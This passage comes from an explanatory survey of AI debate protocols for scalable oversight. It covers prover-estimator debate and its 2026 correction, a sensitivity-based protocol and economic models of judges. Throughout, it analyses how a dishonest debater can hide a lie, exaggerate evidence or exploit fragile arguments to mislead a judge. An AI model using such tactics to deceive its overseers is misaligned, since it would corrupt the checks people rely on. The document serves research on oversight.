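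Bob gives a probability of 0 that the program is free of bugs. He then says that exactly one module is faulty and that each is equally likely to be faulty. Every combination he allows makes the program faulty, which agrees with his first estimate, so Alice earns nothing in this round. She also earns nothing for her answer, because Bob gave it a probability of 0.

Alice can now pick a module and dispute Bob's 90% probability that it is sound. If she says the probability is too low, she gains 0.1 when the module is sound and loses 0.9 when it isn't, for an average of (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0. If she says it is too high, her average gain is also 0. In the older protocols, Bob would have had to pick the faulty module himself, and Alice would have won nine times out of ten. Now she gains nothing, on average, from a flaw that neither of them can find.

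Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of modules, not just for single modules. If he treated the modules as independent, and each of the ten had a 90% chance of having no bugs, the whole program would have a 35% chance of having none. That would contradict his first estimate of 0, and Alice could gain by saying the estimate was too low.

Ignorance is even less useful with more rounds. If Alice again hides one flaw among q sub-claims, Bob's probability for the sub-claim she picks will usually be off by only 1/q. After a second such round, the error will usually be about 1/q².

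If Alice knew which module was faulty and Bob didn't, she could pick it, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. A reader raised this case in response to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the first version. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, so that Bob knows what Alice knows. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

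### How much work Bob has to do

In general, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such probabilities exist. In their proof, Bob starts by giving every combination the same probability. Whenever a test based on Alice's own behaviour can distinguish his estimates from the true answers, he adjusts the estimates to pass that test. This kind of adjustment is called online gradient descent, and a standard theorem about it limits how many times he has to do it.

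The resulting soundness theorem holds for any strategy Alice uses. If she answers a share c of questions correctly, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that can be as small as the designer likes. Bob's strategy needs at most O(q × 2³ᑫ × n × d²/η²) steps for a question of length n, and each step may consult Alice's strategy. The theorem doesn't require Alice's argument to be sturdy. She can't escape it by making an argument that is fragile or impossible to check.

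Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true only if q, the number of sub-claims per round, is small and stays fixed as questions get longer. 2³ᑫ is about a billion with ten sub-claims per round and about 10⁸⁹ with 99. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model might do well with far less. But nobody can use the proof to build Bob, since every adjustment requires the true answers. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists both Bob's extra computing power and this exponential-time construction as open problems. The institute suspects that the second is unavoidable.

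### Why the stakes grow

The soundness theorem would be useless if honest players also gained nothing. An honest Alice needs to gain when Bob assigns a low probability to a true claim, and the fragility of her argument affects whether she does.

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its sub-claims can change the probability of the larger claim by at most ρ × ε. Suppose a claim is true if most of the relevant papers support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting papers would have to fail to overturn the claim. Bob can say there is a 4% chance that a quarter of them, chosen at random, fail together. This lowers the probability that each supporting paper holds up by one percentage point, but lowers the probability of the claim by four. Bob can't get a larger multiple by choosing other combinations of papers to fail, so the smallest ρ for this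 argument is 4.

Bob can use this to hide a lie. Suppose the correct answer is yes and Bob gives it a probability of 0, so his error is 1. To stay consistent, he has to misjudge some sub-claim by at least 1/4. An honest Alice picks the sub-claim with the largest error, and Bob then has to misjudge one of its sub-claims by at least 1/16. Bob's error can keep shrinking as the debate goes on, but the stakes grow at the same rate.

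| Claim under debate | Bob's error | Stake | Alice's gain if Bob stops lying here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original claim | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Sub-claim from the first split | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Sub-claim from the second split | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Sub-claim from the third split | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

If Bob lies, Alice earns 1/64, whether he returns to the truth in a later round or keeps lying until the judge corrects him. If he is honest from the start, she earns only the first term of the payoff, 1/4⁴ = 1/256. Honesty is therefore Bob's best reply, and Alice is guaranteed at least 1/256. In general, the completeness theorem guarantees an honest Alice 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however much computing power Bob has, provided she has a ρ-stable argument and knows the right answer to every sub-claim in it.

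### The error in the first version

The June 2025 version defined stability by conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is true given which earlier ones are true. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, if Bob believes each sub-claim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

This is reasonable if the errors are independent. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim and each has a separate 10% chance of failing, a majority will almost certainly still support it. But suppose Bob says there is a 39% chance that 17 of the 66, chosen at random, fail together. Each paper still has a 90% chance of holding up, but the main claim has only a 61% chance. The old definition did not cover this case, because once one paper has failed, the next has about a 25% chance of failing rather than 10%.

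However, the debate continues with only one sub-claim, and an honest Alice may find that Bob's overall probability for each sub-claim is off by only ten percentage points. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors for the correction, found the mistake. The new definition limits the overall, or marginal, probability of each sub-claim and lets Bob combine the failures as he likes. A majority vote could make errors smaller from one round to the next under the old definition, but ρ is never below 1 under the new one, so errors can at best stay the same size.

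### Training on a payoff of 1/256

At equilibrium, a correct answer earns Alice 1/256 and a wrong one earns her almost nothing, while a single verdict from the judge can move her payoff by as much as 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal takes roughly ρᵈ debates, or 64 here. The 2018 rules could require far more. If Bob picked at random among 99 sub-claims in each of three rounds, he would reach a single hidden flaw about once in 970,000 debates.

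Noise could make the real number much larger than 64. If Alice's payoffs varied with a standard deviation of only 0.1, a developer would have to average about 2,600 debates to reduce the standard error to half of 1/256. Multiplying all the payoffs by 256 wouldn't help, because the noise would grow by the same factor. Each additional round also divides the guaranteed payoff by four, so with ten rounds it is about one four-millionth.

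Training also has to come very close to best play. Suppose that all but 1% of questions have stable arguments, and that Alice can answer every sub-claim for all but 1% of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Alice then gets fewer than 5% of questions wrong in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium that she leads. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, "approximate" means that neither debater could gain more than 1/25,600 by playing differently.

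The recommended training schedule updates Bob several times for every update to Alice, because Alice leads and Bob responds. If Alice's average payoff stays near 1/256 against a well-trained Bob, she is answering almost everything correctly. If it is lower, she is either answering wrongly or has no sturdy arguments to give.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small language models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. The prover's reward stayed near zero or below it, and in the run with the smallest model, the prover barely changed from its starting model. The estimator in that run was right about 60% of the time and did not clearly improve.

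This failure is weak evidence about tiny payoffs, because the debates were kept short. The models seem to have been too weak for the task. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on labels from stronger models instead of on the zero-sum payoff. They blamed a structural mismatch between the incentives and the training method, but agreed that their results do not refute the protocol.

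### Attacking the structure of an argument

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob no longer estimates any probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks one of her sub-claims at random:

1. Alice splits the current claim and says which sub-claims are true. Under the agreed rule, her answers must support what she said about the claim, or she loses.
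2. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is to errors. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with chances that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues there.
4. After d rounds, the judge checks the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least 17 of them. Bob checks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 26% chance of picking one she lied about. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns it. Bob might have to check all 50 to find that error, so he rejects the argument as too sensitive.

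The table assumes that Alice makes the same kind of argument in each of three rounds.

| Papers said to support the claim | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 1 in 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 1 in 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

For very large numbers of papers, a two-thirds majority has a sensitivity of exactly 4.

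These figures are based on fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. A block is a set of sub-claims, and it is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total of all the weights.

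Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. Any sensitive block contains at least 17 papers, so its weight is at least 1, and the weight of all 66 is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

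A second calculation gives the same number. It maximises the total weight assigned to the sensitive blocks, with the limit that the weights of the blocks containing any one sub-claim add up to at most 1. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) presents the two calculations as dual linear programs, so their best values are equal. In prover-estimator debate, the second calculation describes Bob's best way of hiding an error by making sub-claims fail together, which is why stability and fractional block sensitivity are the same condition.

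Bob can also give more weight to a step that matters more. Suppose a conclusion requires a sound method as well as a majority of the 99 papers. The method gets a weight of 1, which raises the sensitivity from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob checks it about a fifth of the time.

Over d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/64. An honest Alice with a sturdy argument never loses, so the debaters can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. In this example, it takes 293 debates to catch a false answer with 99% probability. In general, O(ρᵈ log n) debates are enough to make the chance of missing one very small.

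### Comparing the guarantees

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against false answers | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Honesty is dominant, or nearly so |
| Bob's strategy | Depends on Alice's | The same against every Alice |
| Advantage of honesty for ρ = 4, three rounds | About 1/256 in payoff | 1/64 in chance of winning |

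In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities only have to be right on average, so Alice may benefit from a wrong answer to a particular question. Average accuracy may still be enough for the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, which allows a small share of mistakes. But a developer using that argument also has to show that mistakes at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, and average accuracy does little to show this if one wrong answer could be catastrophic.

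The sensitivity protocol protects every question, even if Alice is far more capable than Bob. Bob only needs to understand how the sub-claims combine, not which of them are true, and an ordinary computer program could do his part. A simple formula gives the weights for a majority vote, but a complicated rule could have as many as 2ᑫ − 1 sensitive blocks to consider.

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is strictly true for Alice if she has a sturdy argument for the correct answer, since she is certain to win whatever Bob does. It is only nearly true for Bob, because if he knows where the flaw is, he does better by going straight to it than by sampling. The difference becomes negligible after enough repetitions.

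Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable with dominant strategies than with a Stackelberg equilibrium, though they did not test this. It is plausible because in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy changes whenever Alice's does. The signal also remains weak unless developers combine many debates into one reward, and every debate that runs to the end needs a human judgement or a good prediction of one.

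### True arguments that lose

Both protocols reject true claims when the only arguments for them are fragile. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, Alice is certain to lose if she says so, so she does better by exaggerating, even when she will probably be caught. With a limit of ρ = 4, she has to name at least 66 papers, so she adds 16 that don't support the claim. In a one-round debate, Bob catches her only 24% of the time. If they repeat the debate 20 times, she gets away with it less than 1% of the time.

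Chains of reasoning are fragile too. If a conclusion requires q steps to all be right, the sensitivity is q. Splitting the chain in half each round reduces the sensitivity to 2 per round, but it takes more rounds, and the sensitivities multiply. A chain of about a million steps takes 20 rounds, and 2²⁰ is about a million, so splitting doesn't reduce the total. A proof checker such as Lean can check long mathematical proofs without a debate, but nothing comparable exists for long legal or scientific arguments.

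The rules do stop Alice's attack on the primality question. If she claims that none of a thousand intervals contains a factor, one false claim overturns her answer, so the sensitivity is 1,000 and she loses at once. She could stay within a limit of 4 by naming only four intervals each round, but after a few rounds the remaining interval would still be far too large for the judge to check.

Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, objected in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the protocol does not solve her original examples. She wrote that anyone can get soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look similar. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors add up, including proofs.

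The 2026 correction addresses a small part of this objection. The old definition required errors to shrink, which ruled out arguments with even one critical step. Under the corrected definition, an argument with three critical steps has a sensitivity of 3, though long chains are still excluded. This helps because, as AISI noted, most practical reasoning has at least one critical step. For instance, someone who misunderstands the question at the start will get everything after it wrong.

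The effect of these rules depends on how often true claims have sturdy arguments. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to testing software, where one debater, Alice, should supply enough tests that the code is probably correct even if the other, Bob, doubts any one of them. They add that people should be suspicious of any argument that needs many imprecise judgements all to be exactly right.

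However, rewarding redundancy gives Alice a reason to present the same evidence several times. If 66 papers all use one faulty dataset, it can be true that each paper supports the claim even though the claim is false. Bob can't expose a lie, because every sub-claim is true. The fault is in the agreed rule that a majority of papers settles the matter. A person has to notice this, and AISI lists how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent as a separate research problem.

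### The limit on questions to a black box

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. They imagined a checker that combines an honest Bob with the judge, sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can question Alice freely. It lacks only people's judgements of the claims at the bottom of the tree, which it has to ask for one at a time. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most ε must ask for at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ of these judgements.

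For ρ = 4, three rounds and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 63 questions. The sensitivity protocol needs at most 293 questions, one per debate, so there is little room for improvement.

The proof relies on a change in people's judgements that the checker would probably miss. Suppose the answer is yes and the checker asks m questions. Because the tree is so sensitive, changing all the judgements in some set at the bottom would reverse the answer, yet the probability that the checker asks about any of them is at most m/ρᵈ. Unless it asks about one of them, it sees the same debate as before and gives the same verdict, which is now wrong. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different.

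Bob's predictions of human judgements count as questions here, so the limit applies to the debaters' computing power as well as to people's time. The limit applies to a given argument, and another argument for the same answer may be less sensitive. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't avoid the limit, because the debaters have to work through all qᵈ claims at the bottom of the tree.

The limit depends on treating human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theory of debate does. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing this assumption. *How to Avoid Debate* gives an example of what more structure can achieve. If the answers to all possible questions follow a low-degree polynomial, a single prover with limited computing power can convince a checker who asks only one question, even when the computation is fragile. This works because two different low-degree polynomials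 agree at very few points, so a random check almost always exposes a false one.

Human judgement has no known structure of this kind. One can convert a database into a polynomial by filling in values between its entries, but no sensible question lies halfway between "Is this study flawed?" and "Is this contract fair?" Li and colleagues thought it implausible that anyone could use the stronger methods on people, since this would more or less require reading the code that implements a person's judgement. They left open whether a weaker assumption about people would be enough.

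They also wondered whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes had hoped for rules that can tell when the debaters would quickly spot a flaw if there were one. Current rules reject both a long proof that a primality test works and a long list of intervals without factors, although mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find.

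## How a judge should choose the winner

In most of the protocols described so far, the judge checks one small claim and the result settles the debate. If no single claim is decisive, the judge has to weigh several arguments from each side. It can take them at face value, as the judge in feature debate does. It can announce a rule for picking the winner and stick to it. Or it can consider why a debater made one argument rather than another, and adjust its beliefs accordingly. Economists studied such judges well before anyone proposed AI debate, and their models lead to different conclusions about whether debate helps at all.

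### Five aspects and two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied an example small enough to solve completely. A listener has to choose between two sides. Five aspects of the question matter equally, and each favours one side or the other, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. The right side is the one favoured by at least three aspects. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, but the listener doesn't. The debaters can't lie, and each can only point to aspects that favour its own side. The listener has time for only two arguments.

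A listener who guessed would be wrong in 16 of the 32 cases on average. Hearing one argument from each side and taking both at face value lowers that average only to 15, because in 30 of the cases both sides can point to something in their favor and the listener still has to guess.

Glazer and Rubinstein found the best rule for each of three procedures:

| Procedure | Best rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
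|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 makes two arguments | It wins with two of aspects 1, 2 and 3, or with both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both make one argument at once | Debater 2 wins if its aspect is next to debater 1's on a circle | 5 |
| Debater 1 makes one argument and debater 2 replies | Debater 2 wins if its reply is on a list for that argument | 3 |

In the first procedure, a listener who accepted any two arguments would make ten mistakes, one for every case in which debater 1 has exactly two aspects. The better rule divides the aspects into two groups and requires two from the same group, which a debater with three aspects can always provide but a debater with two can provide in only four of the ten cases.

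In the third procedure, one of the best rules uses this list:

| Debater 1 argues | Replies that beat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Debater 1 wins if it has some aspect and every aspect that could beat that aspect. This rule picks the wrong winner when debater 1 wins with only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, and when it loses with aspects 1, 3 and 5.

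The list looks arbitrary because all five aspects carry the same weight, yet aspect 4 is a good reply to aspect 3 and a useless reply to aspect 1. The order of arguments also matters. When one debater argues aspect 1 and the other argues aspect 3, whoever speaks first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every best rule depends on order in this way. A rule with only three mistakes can have at most eight winning replies, and there are ten pairs of aspects, so in at least two pairs neither aspect is a winning reply to the other.

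The rule works because a reply also shows which argument the debater could not make. If debater 1 cites aspect 1 and aspect 2 favours debater 2, debater 2 will cite aspect 2 and win. If debater 2 cites aspect 3 instead, it in effect admits that aspect 2 favours debater 1. The listener then knows three aspects from two arguments, and two of the three favour debater 1. Debater 1 is right if at least one of the remaining two aspects also favours it, which has a probability of 3/4.

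People seem to judge replies similarly. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about education in the world's capitals, in which an opponent has shown that standards fell in Bangkok. The students could reply with good news from Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. The students may have chosen nearby cities because they thought neighbouring cities have similar schools, so a third group of 58 considered a debate where this would not apply, about which of two television channels is better. To answer a report about Tuesday's programmes, 69% preferred a report about Wednesday to one about Thursday. These were small, informal surveys, but they fit the idea that people take skipping the nearest example as an admission that it would not help the debater's case.

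However, such habits are far from the best rule. If the listener requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city outside the Far East with another from outside it, the listener reaches seven wrong verdicts.

Glazer and Rubinstein also considered a listener who, instead of following a fixed rule, hears the arguments and picks whichever side is more likely to be right, given the debaters' strategies. The best fixed rule is still part of an equilibrium, so the listener never wants to depart from it and doesn't need to commit to it in advance. But the game has other equilibria. In one of them, debater 1 names the lowest-numbered aspect in its favour, debater 2 replies with the next one in its own favour, and the listener makes seven mistakes despite drawing all the right inferences. Announcing a rule in advance is therefore useful even to a listener who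 reasons perfectly, because the debaters then know which equilibrium to play.

All these mistakes disappear if the debaters can make larger claims. Suppose debater 1 has to list three aspects in its favour, and debater 2 wins by showing that one of them is not in debater 1's favour. The right side then always wins, and the listener only has to check one aspect. Larger claims fix feature debate in the same way.

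### Rewarding the side with more to choose from

Heckett and Conitzer extended this approach to any number of arguments. Their judge knows how likely each scenario is and which arguments each side would have in it, but not which scenario is real. They defined three classes of game:

- In a common knowledge debate game, each debater knows which arguments the other has available, and some wrong verdicts can cost the judge more than others.
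- In a common knowledge distinguishing game, either debater is equally likely to be the one who should win, and the judge only wants to find out which.
- A private information distinguishing game is the same, except that each debater sees only its own arguments.

In the running example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage tends to help the economy. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. Each economist has to submit four examples, which the politician checks. Since both can easily find four, a politician who takes the examples at face value learns nothing.

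The politician can instead put all possible arguments in a random order and choose the debater whose argument ranks higher. If the right side has w possible arguments and the wrong side has l, the wrong side has the highest-ranked one with probability l/(w + l). When an argument is a single example, and the right side has 32 examples and the wrong side has 8, this is 8/40, or 20%. When an argument is a set of four examples, the right side has 35,960 possible arguments and the wrong side has 70, so the error falls to about 0.2%.

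If the economists know each other's examples, the politician can do better still by highlighting about 0.45% of the possible sets of four for each side. A highlighted set beats one that isn't, and a coin toss made in advance decides the winner for each pair of highlighted sets. On average, the right side has 162 highlighted sets to choose from and the wrong side has 0.3. If the wrong side has one, each of the right side's highlighted sets has an even chance of beating it, so the right side can almost certainly find one that does. Heckett and Conitzer calculated an error of at most 0.0035%.

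Suppose the right side always has at least m arguments and the wrong side at most n. As m/n grows, the error from highlighting shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in m/n. The error from ranking is at most n/(m + n). When debaters see only their own arguments, no rule can do much better than ranking in every game. Heckett and Conitzer showed this by constructing games in which every rule has an error of at least n/(2m).

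When debaters have private information, extra arguments can even hurt the right side. Suppose each debater has one move from rock-paper-scissors, and the right side always has the move that beats its opponent's. A judge who follows the ordinary rules is never wrong. But if the right side has all three moves, it no longer knows which one its opponent has, and every possible judging rule picks the wrong side at least a sixth of the time.

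Finding the best rule is hard. A computer can work out the error of a given rule in polynomial time, but deciding whether any rule avoids all errors is NP-complete for all three classes. Heckett and Conitzer proved this by turning each logical formula into a debate game that has a perfect rule exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Even a polynomial-time calculation can be impractical when the table, as in the minimum-wage debate, has about 65 million rows and as many columns. However, a judge can generate a random ranking without any search.

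These rules measure how many arguments a side has, regardless of quality, so they work only if being right gives a debater more arguments to choose from. That is plausible when the arguments are historical examples that the judge can verify, but much less so when debaters can write endless convincing paragraphs for either side.

### An expert and a quack

The judge may still be able to find the better debater even if both can say anything they like. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models an expert who knows the answer to a question and a quack who knows nothing. The answer is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The two speakers each state a number at the same time, and each only wants to be picked by the judge. The judge wants to pick the expert and has an estimate that is within ε of the answer. The speakers do not see this estimate.

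If only one of the two numbers is within ε of the estimate, the judge picks the speaker who gave it. If both are, the judge can't tell who is the expert. Tossing a coin in that case would encourage the quack to choose numbers near the middle of the range, since these are most likely to be within ε of the estimate. With ε = ½, the quack would always say 0, and the judge would then have reason to distrust anyone who said 0.

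In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range. When both numbers fit the estimate, the judge leans towards the more extreme one. In the version of this rule with ε = ½, the judge picks the speaker with the more extreme number half the time if both numbers are close to 0, and up to 5/6 of the time as the more extreme number approaches 1 or −1. This offsets how much less often extreme numbers fit, so the quack has no reason to prefer the middle. The expert has no reason to exaggerate either, because a false number might not fit the estimate.

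The judge picks the wrong speaker with probability ½(ε − ε²/3), which is 21% for ε = ½ and 33% for ε = 1. Hörner and Onuchic proved that the judge can't improve on this by committing to a rule or by holding a longer debate. As long as the expert tells the truth, the judge succeeds exactly when the quack fails, so the two are playing a zero-sum game, in which committing first doesn't help. The judge also has no reason to break the rule, since the rule favours extreme numbers only when both speakers are equally likely to be the expert.

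Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to people who compare two chatbots, only one of which has access to the relevant information. The model is less encouraging when the judge knows nothing about the question, because without an estimate of the answer, the judge couldn't tell the quack's random number from the expert's true one and would be right half the time.

The same can happen even when the judge has a good estimate. If both speakers choose numbers unrelated to the answer, the judge may as well pick a speaker at random. And if the judge picks at random, neither speaker gains by saying anything meaningful. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

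### The case that debate adds nothing

Babbling is the basis of a pessimistic theorem by Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They consider a yes-or-no question with the correct answer Y. Debater A argues for yes and B for no, and each wants only to persuade the judge. Before the debate, the judge has seen their initial answers and reasoning, which together form X₀. Let R₀ be the lowest error rate that any judge could achieve from X₀ alone. The debate then adds messages M. The judge picks the rule J with the lowest error, assuming that the debaters will play whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge:

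V = min over J of [ max over equilibria of P(J(X₀, M) ≠ Y) ]

The theorem is that V = R₀, so the error the judge can guarantee is the same as with no debate. The proof has two parts:

1. The judge can ignore the debate and decide from X₀. Its error is then R₀ in every equilibrium, so V is at most R₀.
2. Whatever rule the judge uses, a debater's chance of winning depends on X₀ and the messages, and the truth doesn't affect it directly. The debaters can also say the same things whether the answer is yes or no. They therefore have an equilibrium in which they use the same strategies in both cases. Their messages then carry no information about Y beyond what is in X₀, so no judge can have an error below R₀, and V is at least R₀.

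The theorem assumes that sending messages has no direct effect on the debaters' payoffs, that the debaters' aims are opposed, and that the judge uses its information as well as possible. It also assumes that each message can shift the judge's odds only by a limited amount, though the proof doesn't use this last assumption.

Chen and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and that debaters may reach a more informative equilibrium, but no such equilibrium exists if both debaters know the answer. For any given rule and X₀, persuading the judge is the same zero-sum game whether the answer is yes or no. A has the same chance of winning in every equilibrium of that game, so the judge says yes equally often in both cases. Its verdict therefore adds no information about the answer beyond X₀.

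Informative equilibria are possible if each debater knows only part of the answer. Take the staircase light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, and suppose Alice can see one switch and Bob the other. Alice wants the judge to say that the light is on, and Bob wants the opposite. The judge asks each debater about their own switch and says "on" if exactly one of them answers "up". A lie would reverse the verdict, but neither debater knows whether that would help, because the other switch is equally likely to be up or down. They may as well tell the truth, and if they do, the judge is always right. If Alice could see both switches, she would lie whenever the light was off.

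Chen and colleagues proposed a collaborative alternative, ColMAD, in which each debater tries to tell the judge as much as possible about the correct answer. They proved that ColMAD's error is at most R₀, and claimed that it is strictly lower whenever the messages contain new information. That claim is slightly too strong, because new information doesn't lower the error if it never changes the judge's answer. For example, if a message moves the judge's confidence in an answer from 90% to either 85% or 95%, the judge still gives the same answer.

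The comparison is also uneven because the definitions use the best equilibrium for collaboration and the worst for competition. In practice, nobody can calculate the collaborative reward without knowing the correct answer, so Chen and colleagues instead instructed existing language models to supply missing points, admit weaknesses and support their claims with exact quotations. These models scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debaters, on a 100-point scale, at finding errors in GPT-4's responses. This supports the instructions, but it does not show what would happen if developers trained debaters on either reward. Some of the advantage may come from the quotations, which the system checks word for word.

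### Models in which competition reveals the truth

Economists have also found many cases in which opposed sides reveal everything. In these models, the truth affects what the sides can say or what they lose by saying it, so the second part of the proof fails.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies senders who commit to their signals. Each side designs a test before anyone knows the result, and the judge sees both the design and the result. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who seems at least 60% likely to be guilty. If either side reveals the whole truth, the judge convicts that 30%.

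If the defence reveals nothing, the prosecution can commission a test that every guilty defendant fails, along with two in seven innocent ones. Half of all defendants fail, and 60% of those are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone who fails. If the defence commissions a test that leaves some doubt, the prosecution can make its own test stricter, so that fewer innocent people fail. Failing it is then strong enough evidence to convict unless the defence's test proves innocence. The judge still convicts every guilty defendant and a few innocent ones, which is more than 30% of defendants in total. The defence can prevent these wrongful convictions only by revealing everything.

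Ravindran and Cui proved a general version of this for any number of senders with zero-sum preferences. With two possible states of the world, every equilibrium reveals the truth as long as the senders care what the judge believes. With more states, every equilibrium reveals the truth exactly when, for each pair of states, some sender's payoff is nonlinear in how the judge divides its belief between them. If the judge has finitely many actions and nobody is indifferent between any two of them in any state, the judge always learns enough to choose the best one.

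These strong results depend largely on the senders' commitment. A side can't hide a test that goes badly or lie about the result, and either side could settle the question alone. Ravindran and Cui found that competition can reduce the information the judge receives if the senders have only a few very limited tests. An AI debater that writes whatever will win has made no such commitment. It would fit the model better if it had to announce an experiment before running it and then publish the result.

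Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, suggest that deploying an AI model with fixed weights is also a kind of commitment, since it fixes how the model will respond in any conversation. They imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each with a goal that combines good treatment for patients with a bias towards one company's drugs. If the biases cancel out, the doctor's goal is an average of the systems' goals. Under certain conditions, the doctor then does as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned system. Collina and colleagues object that Ravindran and Cui's condition for full revelation can't hold if there are more states than actions, but this matters little to a judge who only needs to choose the right action. The result in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* doesn't extend to strictly opposed debaters, because any mixture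 of two opposite goals is either constant or a weaker version of one of them. It requires debaters whose goals also give at least a little weight to what the user wants.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models a receiver who chooses between two actions after hearing from one biased source or from two with opposite biases. The sources can lie, but larger lies bring larger penalties, such as more damage to a source's reputation. The model therefore falls between those in which lying carries no penalty and those in which sources can't lie.

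The receiver's scepticism matters a great deal even with a single source. Suppose a customer should buy a product if its true score is above 0, all scores are equally likely, and the seller can exaggerate by up to ten points. If the customer buys whenever the seller reports at least 5, the seller will report 5 for every product with a true score from −5 to 5, and the customer will buy many bad ones. If the customer insists on at least 10, no product with a true score below 0 can reach it, and the customer never buys a bad one. Under this rule, as under the best rules of Glazer and Rubinstein, the receiver ignores the literal meaning of the report and requires something that only the right side can provide.

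A second source with the opposite bias can expose the first source's exaggerations, but it can also lie. When the two compete, both tell the truth if the score is far from 0, and both sometimes lie if it is close to 0. Sanesi and Vaccari found that adding the second source helps the receiver if that source loses enough by lying. It doesn't always help, since a very sceptical receiver can learn almost everything from one source. They also point out that total welfare may fall when the receiver makes better decisions, because the first source may lose more than the receiver gains.

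The no-gain theorem and Ravindran and Cui's model both assume that the debaters' aims are opposed, but they reach opposite conclusions. The theorem's decisive assumption is therefore that the truth has no effect on what a debater can say, the effort or penalty involved in saying it, or how the judge will respond. Relaxing any part of that assumption can make debate useful. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the truth limits the arguments a debater can make. In Hörner and Onuchic's, the judge's private estimate makes it riskier for a debater to give a false number than a true one.

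The no-gain theorem also assumes that the judge has already drawn every possible conclusion from what it knows. In the debate about counting primes, the question alone determines the answer, so a judge with unlimited computing power would have an error of 0 before anyone spoke. The theorem is true for that judge but irrelevant to a person who can't count the primes. That person can still check whether 9 is prime, and an honest debater can use this to expose a false total. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to debates in which the judge can't test any of the arguments, but a much weaker one when an honest debater can reduce the dispute to something the judge can check.

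## Whether judges choose the right side

The no-gain theorem leaves open whether real judges can test enough of what debaters tell them to choose the right side. Most researchers have studied this by instructing existing language models to debate, without training them on the game.

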